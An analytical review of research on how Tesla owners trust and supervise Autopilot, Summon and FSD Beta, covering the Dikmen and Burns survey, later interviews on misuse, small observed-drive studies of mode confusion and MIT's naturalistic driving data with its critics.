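Summon users reported fewer surprises, with 21 of the 99 (21.2%) describing unexpected behaviour in 27 cases. Most of these were technical problems, typically a lost connection between the phone and the car, which stopped the manoeuvre. None of the reported events caused harm, though other owners have since reported crashes involving Summon.

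| | Autopilot | Summon |
|---|---|---|
| Users who answered | 109 | 99 |
| Had met unexpected behaviour | 62.4% | 21.2% |
| Cases described | 91 | 27 |
| Most common problem | Failure to detect the lane | Technical fault, such as a lost connection |
| Average perceived risk of the event (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 2.14 |
| Recalled trust at first use (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 3.11 |
| Trust at the time of the survey (1 to 5) | 4.02 | 3.80 |

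Dikmen and Burns's claim that Autopilot failures are "extremely common" is hard to judge from these figures because they count people rather than miles. A driver whose car swerved oddly once in six months of daily commuting counts the same as one whose car did it every morning. The numbering of the questions suggests that the form had room for about three events per person, so the 91 cases are examples rather than a full count of failures. The question also asked only about *unexpected* behaviour, so an owner who had learned that the car always lunged at a particular exit may not have reported it.

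The same problem makes it risky to compare Summon with Autopilot. Summon had surprised only a fifth of its users, but many of them had used it just a few times, and each use moved the car no more than 39 feet. It may well have been less reliable than Autopilot per use.

A few of the thesis's totals are slightly inconsistent. For example, one comparison lists 45 people who had experienced no Autopilot failure, but 68 of the 109 people had experienced one, which leaves 41. These discrepancies are too small to change the main results.

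### How trust changed

Owners said they trusted both features more than they had at first. Average trust in Autopilot rose from 2.83 to 4.02 on a five-point scale, and average trust in Summon rose from 3.11 to 3.80. Trust rose even among people who had experienced failures. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, a separate paper on this part of the survey, also reports that trust grew over time regardless of experience.

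The size of the increase is doubtful because the researchers asked about the two periods in different words. For the first use, owners rated their confidence on a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" and gave a trust score from 1 to 5. For the present, they rated how strongly they agreed with the statements "I am confident in the system" and "I can trust the system". Someone whose confidence had stayed moderate would score 3 on the old scale, but might well tick "agree" on the new one and score 4. That alone could produce much of the apparent rise. The change in wording cannot explain why trust rose by 1.19 points for Autopilot and only 0.69 for Summon, since it was the same for both features. That difference is consistent with the researchers' view that familiarity builds trust, because owners had used Autopilot far more.

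All the owners were also recalling their initial trust months later. People who have grown used to something may exaggerate how nervous it once made them, because that makes a better story or because they are comparing it with how comfortable they feel now.

Owners who had experienced an Autopilot failure trusted it less than those who had not, but they also remembered trusting it less on their first drives, so the failure may not explain the difference. Dikmen and Burns think wary drivers may have been quicker to count something as a failure, or may have looked for the system's limits by trying it in places where it was not designed to work. The failure may also have changed how owners remembered their first drives. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would have to ask new owners about their trust before anything went wrong and then follow them for some months.

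Drivers who trusted Autopilot more also tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among drivers who had experienced a failure, how risky they thought it was had almost no relationship with how much they trusted Autopilot. But those who thought it riskier used Autopilot somewhat less often, with a correlation of -0.27. A frightening failure may therefore have led some drivers to use Autopilot less without much changing how much they said they trusted it.

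Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. The survey could not show whether these owners trusted Autopilot the right amount, because the researchers did not test their knowledge of how it made decisions. Owners rated their own knowledge instead, at an average of 3.79 out of 5.

### Where owners got their information

When the Autopilot update arrived, 78.9% of users read about it in the manual or release notes, which the questionnaire listed as a single option, and 74.3% went to online forums. Only 7.3% asked Tesla staff and 3.7% asked friends. For Summon, 81.8% read the manual or release notes and 71.7% used forums. For each update, about 70% of users consulted at least two sources.

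Release notes probably account for most of the first figure. When asked separately how often they looked things up in the manual, owners gave an average answer of 2.24, on a scale where 2 meant "rarely". About a hundred drivers of other cars also completed the survey, and their average was similar, at 2.33.

Owners who skipped the manual could therefore still know some of the rules. Tesla had put its main conditions for Summon in the release notes, so most Summon users had probably read them at least once. Dikmen and Burns suggest that people then went to the forums to learn what the listed limitations meant in practice. Other owners could name a particular exit where Autosteer might lose the lane, which was more specific than Tesla's general warning.

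But forums also spread bad habits. The people there who sound most expert are often those who have pushed the system furthest. Some owners in the survey thought that trial and error should be part of learning to use Autopilot, which on a public road means finding the system's limits with other people nearby.

### Why few owners thought the failures very risky

Dikmen and Burns were surprised that drivers whose cars had veered out of their lanes were not more alarmed. The average rating for Autopilot events was 2.74, closer to "somewhat risky" (3) than to "not too risky" (2). Owners therefore saw some danger, but few of them chose "very" or "extremely" risky.

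The researchers offer three explanations. Owners knew the technology was new and made allowances for it. They were enthusiasts, comfortable with technology and devoted to their cars. And none of the incidents had ended badly.

Making allowances for new technology is probably a better explanation for why people kept using Autopilot than for how they rated it. Six years later, interviewers spoke to people testing FSD Beta, the early version of Tesla's system for city streets. Tesla had warned these drivers in writing that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Many still found its mistakes frightening, even though they were well aware that it was unfinished.

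The FSD Beta testers were enthusiasts too, which is also a problem for the second explanation. The 2016 survey gives it little support. If being comfortable with technology made failures seem less risky, the most expert computer users should have given the lowest risk ratings, but computer expertise had almost no relationship with perceived risk (a correlation of 0.06). This is a weak test, however, because almost everyone in the sample claimed to be good with computers.

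The explanation about harmless outcomes has the most support. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) examines passages from the same later interviews in which drivers talked about both the car's behaviour and how safe they felt. In 28 of these passages, the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Drivers felt unsafe in 21 of them and safe in the other seven. Two drivers said they felt safe because they could quickly take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to override any sudden braking.

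If owners in 2016 reasoned the same way, they were rating both the car and their own ability to correct it, and a swerve towards oncoming traffic felt "somewhat risky" because they had caught it. The ratings would then be a poor guide to how dangerous the same failure would be for a driver looking at a phone. Each failure that ended harmlessly also gave owners more reason to believe they would catch the next one, but they could do so only if they kept watching.

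Dikmen and Burns thought that frequent small failures might be keeping drivers alert, and they warned that drivers could stop paying close attention as Autopilot became more reliable.

### Who answered, and when

The survey's main weakness is its unrepresentative sample. Owners who spend time on Tesla forums are likely to be keener and better informed than those who don't. A quarter of those who started the survey did not finish it. Nearly everyone who answered the questions about Autopilot or Summon was still using the feature, so the results include little or nothing from people who had given it up after a serious crash. Dikmen acknowledges that such people's trust might be quite different.

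The researchers also wrote that they had seen no sign of drivers doing other things while using Autopilot. This is weak evidence, because the questionnaire did not ask what else owners usually did while Autopilot was on. It asked "What were you doing?" only of owners who had experienced a failure, and only about that moment. Asked what they would emphasise to a friend about driving safely, owners recommended staying alert, keeping hands on the wheel and learning the system's limits, but they may not have followed this advice themselves. The researchers themselves described Autopilot as allowing "hands-free driving", which shows how easily people could forget the manual's rule about keeping hands on the wheel.

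The survey closed before the first US death in a car on Autopilot became public. The crash took place in Florida on 7 May 2016, during the two-month survey, but NHTSA and Tesla did not disclose it until 30 June. The survey is therefore a useful record of what early users thought before they had heard of anyone dying, but their trust and risk ratings may have gone out of date within weeks. Tesla had also not yet introduced the lockout, so owners were describing a version of Autopilot that allowed more inattention than later ones.

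### What owners admitted in later interviews

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers over Zoom between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. The sample resembled the one from 2016, with drivers recruited through online Tesla communities, 91% of them men and 30% engineers. But these drivers had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months, while nobody in 2016 could have used it for much more than seven. The interviewer also asked drivers directly whether they kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

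Forty-six owners described taking their eyes off the road while using Autopilot, and 48 described using it on roads or in conditions that Tesla had not designed it for. Twenty-one drove with their hands off the wheel for longer than the system was meant to allow. Fifteen described letting their minds wander or nodding off.

One driver reported going 44 miles on a motorway without looking up. Another answered emails for stretches of 15 to 20 seconds. A third worked on a laptop at about 45 mph on an empty country road and didn't realize the speed limit had dropped until a police officer pulled the car over. Some drivers hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would register a steady pull, as if someone were holding it. One had attached a tungsten bar with Velcro, and another had worked out the right weight in stacks of pennies. A driver who admitted nodding off pointed out that the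 car had not detected it, because a sleeping person's hands can still rest on the wheel.

Nordhoff and colleagues distinguish between deliberate violations and misunderstandings, though they did not measure how common each was. One owner deliberately fitted a tungsten bar to the steering wheel. Another driver at first used Autopilot on ordinary streets without realising that it was meant for motorways. A clearer manual or a better name might have helped the second driver, but not the first.

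Drivers also described benefits. Seventy-three said that Autopilot made driving less tiring or less demanding, and 47 said they noticed more of what was happening around them. They could watch the cars in other lanes because they no longer had to make small steering corrections. One passed the time by counting other drivers who were using their phones, and estimated that about one in ten were. Fifteen said they had become less aggressive. One of them, who had a record of speeding tickets and reckless driving charges, no longer cared about getting ahead.

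The claims about noticing more and the admissions about looking away came from the same group of drivers, and some may have done both on different days. Drivers are poor judges of what they have missed, so cameras in the car are a better way to measure their attention. Autopilot did not cause all of the bad behaviour. The driver who answered emails said they used to read the *Wall Street Journal* on a phone while driving a Honda Civic.

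These numbers show how many of 103 enthusiasts brought up each subject in a long conversation, as sorted by a single researcher. They are not estimates of how common each habit is among Tesla owners. As estimates, they could be too low because some people will have kept quiet about their worst moments, or too high because keen early users may take more risks than the average owner.

Even so, the interviews undermine the reassuring results of the 2016 survey. They may have found more misuse because they asked about it directly, because the drivers had more experience, or because Autopilot had improved. Several drivers said they had relaxed over time as the system proved reliable, which is what Dikmen and Burns had feared. But misuse may have been just as common in the spring of 2016, since the first survey hardly asked about it.

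### Careless with Autopilot, tense with FSD Beta

Most of the people interviewed in 2022 also had FSD Beta, and they used it more cautiously than Autopilot. They most often kept their hands at the bottom of the wheel with Autopilot, but on either side of it, ready to steer, with FSD Beta. When using FSD Beta, drivers held the wheel tightly and kept a foot over a pedal. They compared the system to a drunk toddler or a student driver. Twenty-five said it made driving harder work, and only two described taking their hands off the wheel.

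The same people therefore supervised the worse system more carefully. This fits the theory that people stop watching a machine as it comes to seem reliable, but other differences between FSD Beta and Autopilot could also explain it. FSD Beta drove on city streets, where any driver has more to watch. Tesla had warned its testers bluntly, and had chosen many of them for their high safety scores. They had also used FSD Beta for only eight months on average, and drivers may need longer to become careless. FSD has improved a great deal since 2022, so the vigilance these drivers described may not have lasted.

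Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) used the same interviews in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* to study why drivers switched the systems off and why the systems sometimes switched themselves off. Drivers mostly took over because they expected a failure or had just seen one. They mentioned bad weather, missing lane markings, roadworks, debris and awkward junctions. FSD Beta had steered some drivers towards cars in the next lane, so lane-keeping was still a problem six years after the first survey, though in a different system and on harder roads.

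Drivers sometimes turned FSD Beta off for social reasons: it frightened passengers, annoyed people behind them or made them look incompetent. Embarrassment therefore acted as a safety mechanism, because it made people take control. One driver turned the system off after seeing a woman with a dog at a corner, expecting that the car would probably miss them both but might make an embarrassing turn. Another wanted a bumper sticker apologising to other drivers.

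Phantom braking, when the car brakes hard for no visible reason, had a longer-lasting effect. One driver described slowing from 80 mph to about 40 almost at once and nearly being hit from behind, and stopped using the system for about a month. Others also stopped for a while, or used it only when nobody was behind them. In 2016 trust seemed to rise despite failures, but owners then were averaging over months of experience, and Dikmen and Burns had noted that trust can fall after a failure and later recover. The drivers who stopped and then came back fit that pattern. They would have reported much lower trust if surveyed during the break.

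Often, no one can know whether a takeover was necessary. Several drivers said the car might have corrected itself if they had waited, but they did not want to find out. The number of takeovers is therefore a poor measure of how often the car would have crashed without driver intervention.

The most worrying difference between how drivers used FSD Beta and Autopilot arose when they were tired or had been drinking. Some switched FSD Beta off when they were exhausted because supervising it took too much effort, and one ruled out using it after any alcohol. But in the interviews that Nordhoff and colleagues report, drivers described relying on Autopilot when they were tired or distracted, and one said it was handy after a few too many drinks. Autopilot can help an alert driver watch the road, but a drunk or sleepy driver is relying on a system that needs an alert person to catch its mistakes.

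### Drivers who accepted responsibility

The interviews suggest that people who behaved like this knew the car was their responsibility. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 of the 103 interviews to see whether drivers met the conditions for being held responsible for what the car did. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. For a person to be fairly responsible for a machine, they should understand what it can do, be able to step in and accept responsibility for the outcome.

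The drivers readily accepted responsibility. Nineteen said so explicitly, and one expected to lose in court if he or she tried to blame Autopilot. They also knew the rules about keeping their hands on the wheel and paying attention, but their behavior varied. Twenty-eight said their readiness to step in depended on which system was on, and 26 said the same about their alertness. The drivers were generally more relaxed with Autopilot.

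Counts from interviews like these are rough. Suryana and colleagues count 39 people who drove with both hands on the wheel and 13 who used one, while Nordhoff and colleagues, working from the same set of interviews, count 63 who described driving with one hand. The two teams drew on different questions, and some people in the two-handed group had only answered yes when asked if they kept their "hands" on the wheel.

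These drivers understood Tesla's warnings and accepted that they would be to blame if they ignored them, a finding that doesn't depend on exact numbers. Some ignored the warnings anyway, because after hundreds of uneventful hours they expected nothing to happen. More warnings of the same kind would probably not change their behaviour much.

Other drivers may not know as much as forum enthusiasts do. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) lent a Tesla Model S to ten people in Iowa who had never used Autopilot but owned cars with adaptive cruise control. After two training sessions, each person commuted in the car for a working week and was told to use Autopilot only on the divided motorway between two cities. Nine then answered questions about what the car would do in various situations.

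Eight of the nine knew not to use the system on ice, but only two correctly said the car could not deal with roundabouts, junctions and red lights. Four thought it could handle all three, one thought it could handle roundabouts and red lights but not junctions, and two did not know. The training had not covered these situations, and most had not come up on the commute.

Nine people are too few to support a percentage, but their mistakes show how an owner could misjudge the system. A week of smooth motorway driving taught them nothing about how it handles red lights, and several overestimated what it would do. Reading about someone else's bad experience on a forum might correct that mistake, but an owner who doesn't read the forums could drive for months before discovering it at a junction.

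### Regular users of Autopilot and Super Cruise

All of this evidence comes from Tesla drivers, so it cannot show whether they differ from people who use other companies' systems. In a 2022 survey of regular users by IIHS, the insurers' research body, about 40% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable not watching the road, compared with over half of those who used Cadillac's Super Cruise.

Regular users of Super Cruise were more complacent than regular users of Autopilot, which makes it harder to blame the name "Autopilot" for drivers' overtrust. When IIHS asked the public about product names in 2019, "Autopilot" was the most misleading and "Super Cruise" was much less so. If names had a strong and lasting effect on how people use these systems, Autopilot's regular users should have been the more complacent group.

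The way the two systems work offers a better explanation. Super Cruise can steer for an hour without anyone touching the wheel, so it may seem more capable than a system that repeatedly prompts drivers to hold it. Some drivers may also feel free to look away because they expect Super Cruise, which monitors their eyes with a camera, to warn them. If so, their comfort partly reflects trust in the warning, and they may not look away for long. The survey recorded what people felt comfortable doing, not what they did.

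The comparison is limited because Cadillac and Tesla attract different buyers, and nobody assigned drivers to one system or the other. By 2022 Tesla owners had also seen years of news about Autopilot crashes, which may have made some of them drive more carefully, or at least answer surveys more cautiously. Autopilot's users might have been even less complacent if Tesla had given the system a different name.

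The two IIHS surveys can both be right because they covered different groups of people. A name matters most to someone who knows little else about the product, such as a buyer or a friend borrowing the car. A regular user has months of experience, and the interviews suggest that a long run of uneventful drives can make people complacent whatever the system is called. A better name could have kept some newcomers from forming a dangerous first impression, but half of the regular users of Cadillac's system, which had a better name, still felt comfortable with their eyes off the road.

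## What happened on observed drives

Owners can report only what they noticed, so their accounts can miss mode confusion. A driver who wrongly believes that Autopilot is steering may find out only when the car drifts, and may then remember the drift as the car's mistake. Two small studies of early Autopilot avoided some of this problem by keeping records at the time. In one, a researcher took notes on her own driving for six months. In the other, a team filmed 12 people who had never used Autopilot before.

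### Six months with a Model S

In 2017, Mica Endsley, who had studied situation awareness since the 1980s, published an account of six months with a Tesla Model S. She recorded her problems with the automated features and rated her own awareness. She lost track of the automation, although few customers are likely to have known more about how this happens.

*Acclimatizing to automation*, by Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, summarises Endsley's results. She had less to do to control the car, so she could give more attention to traffic and road signs, and her situation awareness increased. But she also experienced mode confusion, unexpected changes in what the automation was doing, and lapses of attention.

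These results are compatible because her awareness varied more with Autopilot than in manual driving. Steering by hand forces a driver to keep looking at the road, and Autopilot largely removes that pressure. A driver whose awareness is always 3 out of 5 may be safer than one who is usually at 4 and occasionally at 1. The second driver is more aware on average, but a lorry may pull out when their awareness is at 1.

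Self-ratings are also weak evidence of awareness. Endsley devised an objective test, in which the researcher freezes a simulation and asks the person what was going on. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, list it as a method for virtual environments, since traffic on a public road can't be paused. Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk* describes a simulator experiment in which people rated their awareness higher when the car drove itself, yet took longer to react to hazards, including a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a sign. Nordhoff and colleagues give a similar warning about owners' reports that they noticed more with Autopilot on.

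However, Endsley may really have noticed more. De Winter and colleagues point out that automation can improve awareness in drivers who have a reason to stay attentive, probably because it frees their eyes and minds for the road. Endsley had such a reason because she was writing a study, but most drivers don't.

Autopilot also changed the driver's task. A manual driver makes small, continuous adjustments to steering and speed. With Autopilot, Endsley instead gave the car a series of separate commands and made more complex decisions. Near roadworks, for example, a driver using Autopilot has to work out how to get through the cones and also judge whether the car can handle them, which functions to switch off, and when.

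The modes sometimes interacted in ways she had not expected. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, describe a situation that could arise in many Level 2 cars. A driver has set the cruise control to 70 mph but is stuck behind a lorry doing 55. The driver steers onto an exit road and the lorry carries straight on. With the road ahead clear, the car accelerates towards 70 as it approaches the bend. The cruise control is working as designed, but the driver expected the car to slow down.

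Endsley also reported problems with training and with forming an accurate idea of how the system worked. A Tesla representative had told her it was 100% reliable, which probably made this harder. Months of practice did not fully solve the problem, and Banks and colleagues suggest this was partly because Tesla kept issuing updates that subtly changed how the car behaved.

Her ratings of trust, satisfaction and usefulness nevertheless rose gradually over the six months. Her workload rating, on a scale from 0 to 5, was low from the start and fell from about 1.3 in the first two months to 1.0 in the next two. She made these ratings during the study, whereas the owners in Dikmen and Burns's survey had to recall their first drives months later. The growth in trust that those owners reported is therefore probably not just an error of memory.

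One driver's experience cannot show how common these problems were. Endsley was looking for them, so she probably wrote down moments that someone else would have forgotten by the end of the trip. But her experience shows that mode confusion can happen to a well-informed driver who is trying hard to avoid it.

### Twelve first-time users in Warwickshire

Banks and colleagues studied people who knew much less about Autopilot. They analysed video from an experiment that Alexander Eriksson describes in his doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017). Eriksson wanted to know how long drivers take to switch between manual and automated driving when nothing is urgent.

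Six men and six women each drove a Model S for about 40 minutes on a main road and two motorways, the M40 and M42. All had used driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control and had completed extra driver training for insurance purposes, but none had used Autopilot. A safety driver sat beside them and an experimenter sat in the back. For about 20 minutes of motorway driving, a tablet next to the instrument panel showed an icon and played a spoken message every 30 to 45 seconds, prompting them to take control or hand it back.

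| What the team recorded | Times | Drivers (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent message to hold the steering wheel | 20 | 11 |
| Escalation of that message to a tone | 7 | 5 |
| Alarm telling the driver to take over immediately | 2 | 2 |
| Collision warning | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberate test of the system's limits | 2 | 2 |
| Mode confusion | 5 | 4 |
| Activity unrelated to driving | 3 | 2 |

Only one driver kept their hands on the wheel throughout. This fits Carsten and Martens's view that drivers see little sense in a system that steers for them but still requires them to hold the wheel. The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers reminded drivers that they were responsible for safety and didn't actively encourage them to let go, but did encourage them to drive in whatever way felt comfortable.

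Banks and colleagues put the hands-free time at 21.75 minutes out of about eight hours, or less than 5%. The true figure must be higher, because their total matches 60 seconds for each of the 20 messages plus 15 seconds for each of the seven escalations, which leaves out every hands-free spell that ended before a message appeared. For half of each drive, drivers were prompted to switch modes every 30 to 45 seconds and could rarely go a full minute without touching the wheel, so most of the messages probably came during the other 20 minutes of each drive.

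The activities unrelated to driving were fairly mild. One driver drank coffee for about eight seconds and took another three to put the cup down, with no hands on the wheel and, judging by posture, no attention on the road. The road was clear, and people drink coffee in ordinary cars too. The same driver turned round for a few seconds at a time to talk to the experimenter in the back. This is more worrying because the driver did not keep glancing back at the road, which people usually do when they are steering. An owner driving alone would not have been distracted by an experimenter, but might have been distracted by a phone.

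A false alarm from Autopilot made another driver more cautious. As the car approached a stationary vehicle in a right-turn lane, it sounded a collision warning, though a person driving manually would not have thought the situation dangerous. The driver, whose hands were already on the wheel, took over and did not use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip.

### Seventy-seven seconds without hands

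One driver let go of the wheel as soon as Autopilot came on. The driver seemed to be relaxed and watching the surroundings. After a minute, the car displayed a silent message to hold the steering wheel, but the driver did not notice it. Fifteen seconds later the car sounded a tone, and the driver looked confused. The safety driver told them to look at the instrument panel and put their hands back on the wheel, which took another two seconds.

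Banks and colleagues do not give the car's speed in this episode. At 70 mph, the British motorway limit, a car covers 31.3 metres per second:

| Time | What happened | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Driver switches on Autopilot and lets go | 0 |
| 60 s | Silent message appears | 1.17 miles (1.88 km) |
| 75 s | Tone sounds | 1.46 miles (2.35 km) |
| 77 s | Hands return to the wheel | 1.50 miles (2.41 km) |

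A driver who obeyed the silent message instantly would therefore have travelled more than a mile without holding the wheel. The 15 seconds before the tone added about 470 metres. Carsten and Martens report a longer wait in a Model S, about three minutes before the first message, which is three and a half miles at the same speed.

Banks and colleagues describe the driver's reaction to the tone as mode confusion. The term fits only loosely, because Autopilot was on and the driver presumably believed it was. The driver had missed the message, so the tone came without an explanation.

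They also conclude that the silent message was not noticeable enough. That is a fair criticism of a safety warning, but the message worked more often than not. Thirteen of the 20 messages never escalated because the driver responded within 15 seconds. Six of the 11 drivers who received a message never needed the tone.

Spoken prompts seem to have worked faster. In Eriksson's experiment, drivers on the road took a median of 3.08 seconds to resume control when the tablet prompted them. The comparison is biased towards the spoken prompts, since the drivers knew that more were coming and were there to respond to them. Even so, the slowest response took 15.41 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 480 metres. Eriksson had told drivers to wait until they felt it was safe, so a slow response did not necessarily mean that the driver was inattentive. But he argues that designers should plan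 for slow responses as well as typical ones.

### A car with nobody steering

The second episode began as a test. A driver with Autopilot on signalled to leave the main carriageway and asked, "will it do it?" The driver was watching closely, with both hands hovering beside the wheel, but had nudged it enough to switch off Autopilot's steering.

The driver didn't notice that Autopilot wasn't steering and kept their hands hovering near the wheel, waiting to see whether Autopilot would take the exit. When the car stayed on the carriageway, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". The driver thought they had been supervising a test of Autopilot, but nobody had been steering.

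The cruise control was still on, so the car kept its speed. If the driver had switched everything off by braking, the loss of speed would have been a clue.

A driver has little time to discover such an error. A British motorway lane is about 3.65 metres wide and a Model S about 2 metres, which leaves roughly 0.8 metres on each side when the car is centred. At 70 mph, a car pointing half a degree away from the direction of the lane drifts sideways by about 27 centimetres a second and reaches the lane marking in about three seconds. Tesla's alarm for unintended overrides was meant for this situation, but it sounded only once the car had crossed the line.

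Another driver tried to switch on Autopilot with the control stalk and then let go of the wheel, although the instrument panel showed the car was still in manual mode. The driver checked the panel and quickly took the wheel again. In some other cases, drivers were confused because they misread the display.

Drivers were confused five times in about eight hours of driving, in an experiment that had them switch modes unusually often. Twelve drivers making about 24 prompted switches each would have made fewer than 300 in total, so they were confused about once every 60 switches. At that rate, a commuter who switched Autopilot on and off once in each direction would be confused about every three weeks. An experienced owner would probably do better than a novice following prompts. But the researchers counted a confusion only when drivers said the car was in the wrong mode, so they may have missed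 drivers who were confused but kept quiet.

Later drivers made the same mistake. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of groups travelling in a Tesla Model X, an experimenter asked one driver to turn Autopilot back on, and the driver replied, "I thought it was on". A passenger then asked whether Autopilot had handled the twisty stretch they had just passed, and the driver decided it had probably been off. The researchers suspect that passengers made such confusion more likely by distracting the driver.

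### Watching the road and missing the display

Banks and colleagues see a paradox in the 77-second episode. Autopilot lets drivers spend more time watching the traffic, as a supervisor should, but this leaves less time for the instrument panel, where the car displayed its first request to hold the wheel and the icon that showed whether Autosteer was on. A driver could therefore become more aware of the road while becoming less aware of whether the car was steering.

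Eriksson's team had specifically told the 12 drivers to keep track of Autopilot's state, but four still lost track of it. Carsten and Martens explain that such advice is hard to follow when a system drops out silently and only an icon changes colour. Drivers watching the road will see the change only by chance, and to keep checking for it they have to look away from the road.

Tesla's detailed display showed the surrounding vehicles and lane markings that the car had detected. Carsten and Martens think it was better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene. The detail kept drivers' eyes inside the car for longer, and drivers could not easily tell what the car had failed to detect. They recommend a sound whenever the automation disengages, even if the driver is already holding the wheel. Endsley similarly concluded from her own drives that a lack of noticeable audio warnings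 contributed to mode confusion.

The Warwickshire videos do not prove the paradox, though it is plausible. The camera filming the drivers was mounted on the roof behind them, so the team had to judge where they were looking from their head and body positions. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed eye tracking to establish where drivers were looking when the message appeared. They also had no comparable recordings of the same people driving manually. Larger video studies have since measured drivers' glances directly.

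### Whether anyone could do the job well

Banks and colleagues argue that the monitoring role is an impossible task, and they blame designers for what look like driver errors. They would abolish the role. The car should automate either steering or speed and leave the other to the driver, or it should do all the driving itself, as at Level 4.

Their 12 drivers provide only modest support for such a drastic proposal. By their own account, most drivers did act as monitors, and only two did anything unrelated to driving. The proposal depends more on earlier vigilance experiments and on the expectation that drivers would become less careful with practice, which a 40-minute drive cannot test. The safety driver also complicates the findings, because some people behave better when watched and others relax when a professional is there to catch their mistakes.

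Heikoop and colleagues observed nine drivers, also new to Autopilot, for somewhat longer. In March 2016, each driver followed another car on English motorways for two drives of about 32 minutes. Heart rates and self-reported workload were lower on the second drive, and manual overrides fell from nine to four. Drivers seem to have settled in within an hour, though part of the change may have come from getting used to the electrodes on their chests. On one of the two drives, they also had to press a button at every bridge they passed under, and they did so for 88% of them. Nobody did the same task while driving manually, so it is unclear whether drivers missed more bridges with Autopilot than they would have without it.

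Experienced users probably relax further. Heikoop and colleagues cite a study in which seven people already familiar with the Tesla rated their workload at 10% on an empty motorway, while eight newcomers rated theirs at 25%. These groups are tiny, but the difference suggests the Warwickshire drivers found Autopilot harder work than an owner would. An owner has more attention to spare, and may use it to watch the traffic or to do something else.

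De Winter and colleagues debate haptic shared control as an alternative to abolishing the monitoring role. In this design, the driver and the car both apply force to the steering wheel. A small nudge would adjust the car's path without switching off its steering, which should prevent the confusion that arose at the motorway exit. One of the three researchers argues for this approach, while another thinks handing control back and forth is more promising for road safety. They eventually agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and handovers work better in simple ones. Most of a motorway is simple, but the driver who thought Autopilot was still steering had chosen to test it at an exit, where the surroundings are more complex.

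## Where drivers looked: recordings from instrumented cars

Banks and colleagues filmed their drivers from behind. Other researchers filmed drivers' faces over weeks or years of ordinary driving, and their results seem to conflict. In one study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Tesla drivers dealt with more than 8,000 difficult moments on Autopilot and never responded late. In other studies, some from the same MIT group, drivers using Autopilot took longer looks away from the road and spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

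### How an instrumented car records a driver

In a naturalistic driving study, people make the trips they would have made anyway, with no experimenter in the car and no set tasks. Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, describe one such study, which fitted recording equipment to 23 Tesla Model S and Model X cars and six cars of other makes. One camera filmed the driver's face, another the cabin and a third the road ahead. Some cars had a fourth camera on the instrument panel. A recorder also logged the car's position and the messages on its internal network. Some people drove their own cars with the equipment for more than a year, and others borrowed an MIT car for a month. By the team's count, the project had recorded 122 drivers, 511,638 miles and 7.1 billion frames of video.

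To measure glances, someone labels every frame of a clip with the place where the driver is looking. The usual categories are the road, the mirrors, the instrument panel, and the lap or "centre stack" (the middle of the dashboard, where a Tesla has its touchscreen). A 20-second clip at 30 frames a second has 600 frames. If the driver is looking at the touchscreen in 66 frames in a row, that is one off-road glance of 2.2 seconds. The car's data show whether Autopilot was on at the time.

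The recordings were too long to label entirely by hand. The face video alone came to 2.2 billion frames, or roughly 20,000 hours. Fridman and colleagues wrote software to process whole trips, but most of what researchers know about Autopilot drivers comes from people labelling short clips. Researchers had to choose which clips to use, and many chose the seconds around a disengagement.

### No late responses in 8,700 difficult moments

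Lex Fridman's team published *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* in 2019. The drivers it studied covered 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. The team reviewed clips of 18,928 disengagements for "tricky situations", which could in theory have ended in a crash. Several people reviewed each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time. They decided that every driver had done one or the other.

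According to Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary posted on the technology site Slashdot, the drivers travelled 323,384 miles in all. They acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the tricky situations and responded promptly once it had in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other". Rei counts 8,682 tricky situations, while the paper's abstract, which is the better authority, gives 8,729. The difference of 47 cases does not affect the result.

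Together these figures imply about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, with a disengagement every six miles and a tricky situation every 13. Early Autopilot therefore needed a lot of help. Fridman's team thought drivers did so well partly because they had learned the system's limits by using it and ran into those limits too often to trust it blindly. Dikmen and Burns had reasoned the same way, and their worry about a more reliable Autopilot applies here too. Rei notes that fewer than a quarter of the cars had even the second generation of Tesla's hardware, so the finding mostly concerns the early system.

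The team measured what it called "functional vigilance", which covers both noticing a critical signal and judging when and where to drive manually. A driver who reads messages on an empty stretch of motorway but takes over before the roadworks is functionally vigilant, even though Tesla's manual forbids reading messages.

Musk publicised the study on Twitter as evidence that Autopilot drivers stay alert. Edward Niedermeyer objected in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, mainly because of who took part. MIT recruited owners through flyers, forums, social networks and word of mouth, and Niedermeyer thought these owners were likely to be fans of the company, and perhaps shareholders, who would drive carefully on camera to make Autopilot look good. People who borrowed MIT's cars had passed a check of their criminal and driving records and received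 more training than an ordinary buyer. The data also contained no crashes. Fridman's team had itself pointed out that its drivers were unusually comfortable with technology, that none were teenagers and that problems might emerge over a longer period.

Niedermeyer disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that he was publishing without giving Fridman space to reply. He suspected the researchers of wanting a result that favoured Tesla, but his criticisms of the sample are valid whether or not they did. He also quoted an earlier remark by Musk that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent, which makes it harder to cite a study of regular users as reassurance.

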